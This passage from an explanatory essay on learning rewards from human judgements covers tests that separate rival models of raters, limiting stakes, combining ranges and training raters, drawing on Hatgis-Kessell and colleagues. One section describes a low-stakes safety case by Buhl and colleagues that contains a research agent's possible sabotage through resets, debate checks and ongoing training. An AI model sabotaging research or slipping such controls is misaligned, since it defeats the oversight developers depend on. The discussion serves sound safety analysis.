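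A wide range also doesn't mean that doing nothing is right. In the table, the fallback gives up a benefit of 10 if M1 is true. A developer who chooses the fallback should justify that loss, just as one who chooses P1 should justify the risk of −20.

### What to do when no option is acceptable

The most direct response is to collect data for which the models' predictions differ. Suppose M1 assumes that raters ignore length, while M2 assumes that they give the longer of two answers a bonus of 1.00, with β = 1. The developer could show raters pairs of answers that say the same thing at different lengths, rather than collect more votes on the old comparisons. M1 predicts that 50% will choose the longer answer, and M2 predicts 73%. With 100 votes the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result would usually favour one model clearly. This test assumes that raters don't value length for its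 own sake.

We can also calculate what such a test is worth. If M1 and M2 are equally likely, the best option is P2, with an average value of 1. A developer who knew the true model would choose P1 under M1 and the fallback under M2, for an average of 5, so a perfect test is worth up to 4. The wrong data may be worth nothing. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision maker who doesn't know how the data arise. The worst-case regret in that setting stays above zero even with unlimited data.

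If the disagreement is about a judge's errors, Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default whenever there is a budget for one, though the audit works only if the auditors are right.

Another response is to limit the stakes. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run and use the paper only if it passes repeated checks by debate. They also keep training the agent while it is in use. They aim to ensure that the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, stays small compared with what is at stake.

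Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and sabotage would require 50 bad ones. An error rate of 1% gives about ten bad actions, and it would take a rate of 5% to reach 50 on average. The developer no longer has to know the exact error rate, only that it is far enough below 5% to leave a margin for chance. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, so they don't need to know which errors are harmful. A developer could similarly limit the possible loss from P1 by trying it on 1% of users. If harm is proportional to the number of users, that loss falls from 20 to 0.2.

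Limiting the stakes doesn't work when a few errors can do enormous harm. Buhl and colleagues say their low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and their overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

If the developer can't narrow the range or limit the harm, the honest course is to report the whole set of answers and not claim any ranking that depends on where in that set the truth lies. Sometimes several wide ranges combine into a narrow one. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 50% and 60%. An analyst could combine ranges from several groups of raters the same way, but only if the groups want the same things.

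### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer to fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with people who compared paths of a vehicle on a grid. They first taught everyone what each event was worth, then tried to make people judge the paths by partial return (the reward collected along the path), by regret, or by the change in expected return. The table shows how often people's choices matched the target model, with no allowance for noise.

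| Intervention | Target model | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show each path's regret | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch tasks | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach the rule, then switch tasks | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
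| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword the question, with luck involved | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword the question, with luck involved | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the score or regret had a large effect, but developers can do that only if they already know the true reward. Teaching people the rule worked in every test except one of the four, regret in a new task, where people taught regret reported more trouble concentrating than people taught partial return. Rewording the question had much less effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, but asking which showed better decision-making had no clear effect. Another question was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards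 regret instead, on a measure that allows for noise.

The groups were small, with 39 to 43 people each in the first experiment and nine or ten in the others. The statistical tests compared individual choices, but each person made dozens of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

Rewards weren't always better when people's judgements matched a model more closely. After people learned to judge by partial return, the rewards inferred under that model often led to poor policies. Even when people follow partial return faithfully, their judgements can fail to show whether the vehicle should ever reach its destination. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one of the two paths reached the destination. In most of the other experiments, the interventions tended to produce better policies.

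These interventions could improve the measurement or change the preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people express a fixed reward, and their results partly support this. Each intervention generally brought choices closer to its own target model than to the other model, which wouldn't have happened if people had simply learned more about the reward. The inferred rewards were also often closer to the one people had been taught.

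But the researchers had told people what to want, so the experiments couldn't show what happens to preferences that people bring with them. The training also changed the question, so that people who had learned partial return were asked which path had the highest score so far instead of which path they preferred. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret. Yet they followed the partial return rule on three-quarters of comparisons, so some of their answers reflected the rule instead of their own judgement.

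Chatbot developers might similarly tell raters to ignore length. That would improve the measurement if raters like long answers only out of habit, but it would hide a real preference if they value the extra detail. Training raters also removes a check on the model of human judgement, because a good fit no longer shows that the model describes how people naturally judge.

Developers could keep some of that information by leaving one group of people untrained and comparing the policies that result from each group's answers. If the policies differ, people from both groups could use each policy for a while without knowing which is which, then choose one to keep. Alternatively, developers could collect separate answers under different models and learn from both, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest.
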